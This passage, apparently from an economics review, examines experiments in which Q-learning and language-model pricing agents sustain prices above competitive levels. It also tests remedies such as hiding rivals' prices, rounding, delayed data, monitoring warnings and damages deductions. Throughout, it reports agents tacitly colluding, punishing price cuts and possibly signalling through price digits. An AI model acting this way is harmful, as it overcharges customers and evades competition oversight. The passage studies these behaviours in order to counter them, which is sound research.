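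Restricting what Q-learning agents see can make their high prices more durable. Eschenbaum and colleagues' trained agents fell back to competitive play with new partners. They also trained agents whose state was only their own last price, and according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this restriction made collusion robust across contexts. With 20 possible prices, such an agent has 20 states instead of 400, and it can't fit its strategy to the quirks of one partner's prices.

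Once frozen, an agent that sees only its own last price can't respond to its partner. From a given starting price, it follows the same path whoever it faces, so high prices survive rematching with a new partner almost by construction. The agent can't punish a price cut or read a signal, and a rival that kept learning could undercut it without retaliation. A rematching test that checks only whether prices stay high would wrongly suggest that the agent has a strategy for cooperating with strangers.

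Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found two ways that Q-learning agents can earn high profits in simulated financial markets. The agents trade on private information about an asset's value, and each earns more if all of them trade cautiously. Other investors' random trades also move the price, which makes it harder for an agent to tell whether a rival has traded aggressively. With little of this noise, the agents learned to punish suspicious price movements. Punishment no longer worked when there was a lot of noise, but profits stayed above the competitive level because the agents shared a learning error. Aggressive trades expose an agent to more noise, and it gives them up after a few unlucky losses without learning that they are profitable on average.

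Hiding rivals' behavior can remove one cause of high prices but leave another in place, because agents can make the same mistakes without seeing each other.

Information about rivals can also speed up competition. Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard learning algorithms against each other for ten million periods in the market with identical products. Some algorithms use the rival's price to calculate what each of their own other possible prices would have earned, and others learn only from their own profit. When both firms used the rival's price, the market became competitive within the first 10,000 periods. When neither did, the median time was 600,000 periods. Two copies of UCB, which ignores the rival's price, again kept prices high. A rule that hid competitors' prices from every pricing program could therefore slow down the programs that would otherwise compete hardest.

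### Finer grids and rounded prices

A regulator could also leave prices visible but limit which prices firms may charge. Requiring rounded prices would remove the digits that might carry a code. The closest experiment with Q-learning agents does the opposite and gives them more prices to choose from.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso divided the same price range into 15, 50, 100 or 200 prices and trained 1,024 pairs of agents for two million periods each time:

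| Number of prices | Step between prices | Entries in each agent's table | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.9 cents | 3,375 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 1.1 cents | 125,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.5 cents | 1 million | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.3 cents | 8 million | 0.23 |

They had expected this decline, because the same amount of experimentation leaves fewer trials for each entry in a larger table. Each agent updates one entry per period, so with 200 prices at least three quarters of the table must keep its starting values. Nearly all the pairs also ended at the same price level on the two finest grids, with a standard deviation across pairs below 0.003. Prices should have varied more if each pair had developed its own convention.

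Longer training would probably raise the figures for fine grids. Calvano and colleagues trained agents with 100 prices until their strategies settled and found a profit gain of 70%, whereas an index of 0.24 corresponds to a gain of only about 37%. Much of the decline may therefore come from agents that had not finished learning.

The experiment does not support rounding prices as a remedy. If anything, the agents with the coarsest price grid charged the most, and Klein's agents also settled on fixed high prices more easily when they had fewer prices to choose from. But none of these agents could read digits, so we can't infer from their results what would happen if rounding destroyed a code carried in the digits.

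Rounding also makes it easier for the firms to coordinate. Patient firms in the test market can sustain any of 45 whole-cent prices, and a signal might help them choose one. If every price had to be a multiple of ten cents, only 1.50, 1.60, 1.70, 1.80 and 1.90 would lie between the competitive and monopoly levels. The firms would then need a code less, because they would be more likely to agree without one. Price cuts would also be harder to disguise, since the smallest cut would be ten cents.

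Language-model agents provide some direct evidence. In the study by Bichler and colleagues, the 21-price grid has three-cent steps in the standard market, so an agent near the monopoly price gives up more than 4% of a period's profit to signal with even the smallest price increase. If low-cost changes in the final digit had been holding prices up, the grid should have lowered them, but the index was 1.09 with the grid and 0.97 without it. This is weak evidence against a digit code because the agents on the grid could still have developed a costlier one, though their prices had stopped changing by the end.

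Rounding only the prices that rivals see would hide small price cuts as well as small messages, which should make high prices harder to defend. Suppose firms could charge any price but a platform showed competitors' prices to the nearest ten cents. A firm at 1.90 could cut to 1.86 and raise its profit by about 5% while its rival still saw 1.90. However, customers must see the exact price, so a rival's program could look it up as a customer would.

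These experiments also didn't test delayed data. The agents with five periods of raw history saw only recent prices, whereas the RealPage settlement lets the company train its models on old private data but not on recent data. Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could give pricing agents delayed or summarized market data, but warn that this wouldn't guarantee competitive prices. Their evidence supports the suggestion about summaries better than the one about delay.

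### Lower prices without hiding anything

Other interventions can lower prices while agents keep a full view of the market. Garra tested three on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, with seven runs for each instruction text. One added a warning to the prompt that the market was being monitored. Another deducted expected damages from the agents' profits, and the last added a third seller that set random prices around 1.47.

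| Intervention | Index, profit text | Index, undercutting text | Profit-text runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The damages treatment comes closest to an intervention on information, since it changes the profit figure that agents read. In each period, the agent's record shows

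$$\tilde\pi = \pi - \phi X,$$

where $\pi$ is the profit it actually made, $\phi$ is the chance that a regulator would detect the overpricing, and $X$ is the overcharge it has built up so far. The chance of detection rises with the average market price. Agents don't know about the formula, and a search of their notes found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. High prices simply looked less profitable. By the last 50 periods, the deduction averaged under 5% of profit for agents with the profit text, and their prices were about 2% above the competitive level.

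These agents still saw their rival's exact price in every period, so they could have used prices as a code or a threat. Yet a modest change in recorded profits brought prices down. The high prices in the untreated runs evidently depended on the agents' estimates of what was profitable, and may not have required a code.

Seven runs are too few for precise estimates. With the warning, the difference between the two instruction texts was still 0.29 on the index, though it was no longer statistically significant. The third seller had the largest effect, which is also the hardest to interpret. Garra allowed for the extra competition by lowering the competitive benchmark to 1.38, and the agents still priced below it. The new seller took customers from both firms, and its random prices made it harder to tell from the firms' sales how their own prices had affected demand. A third seller that always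 charged 1.47 would add much the same competition without the noise.
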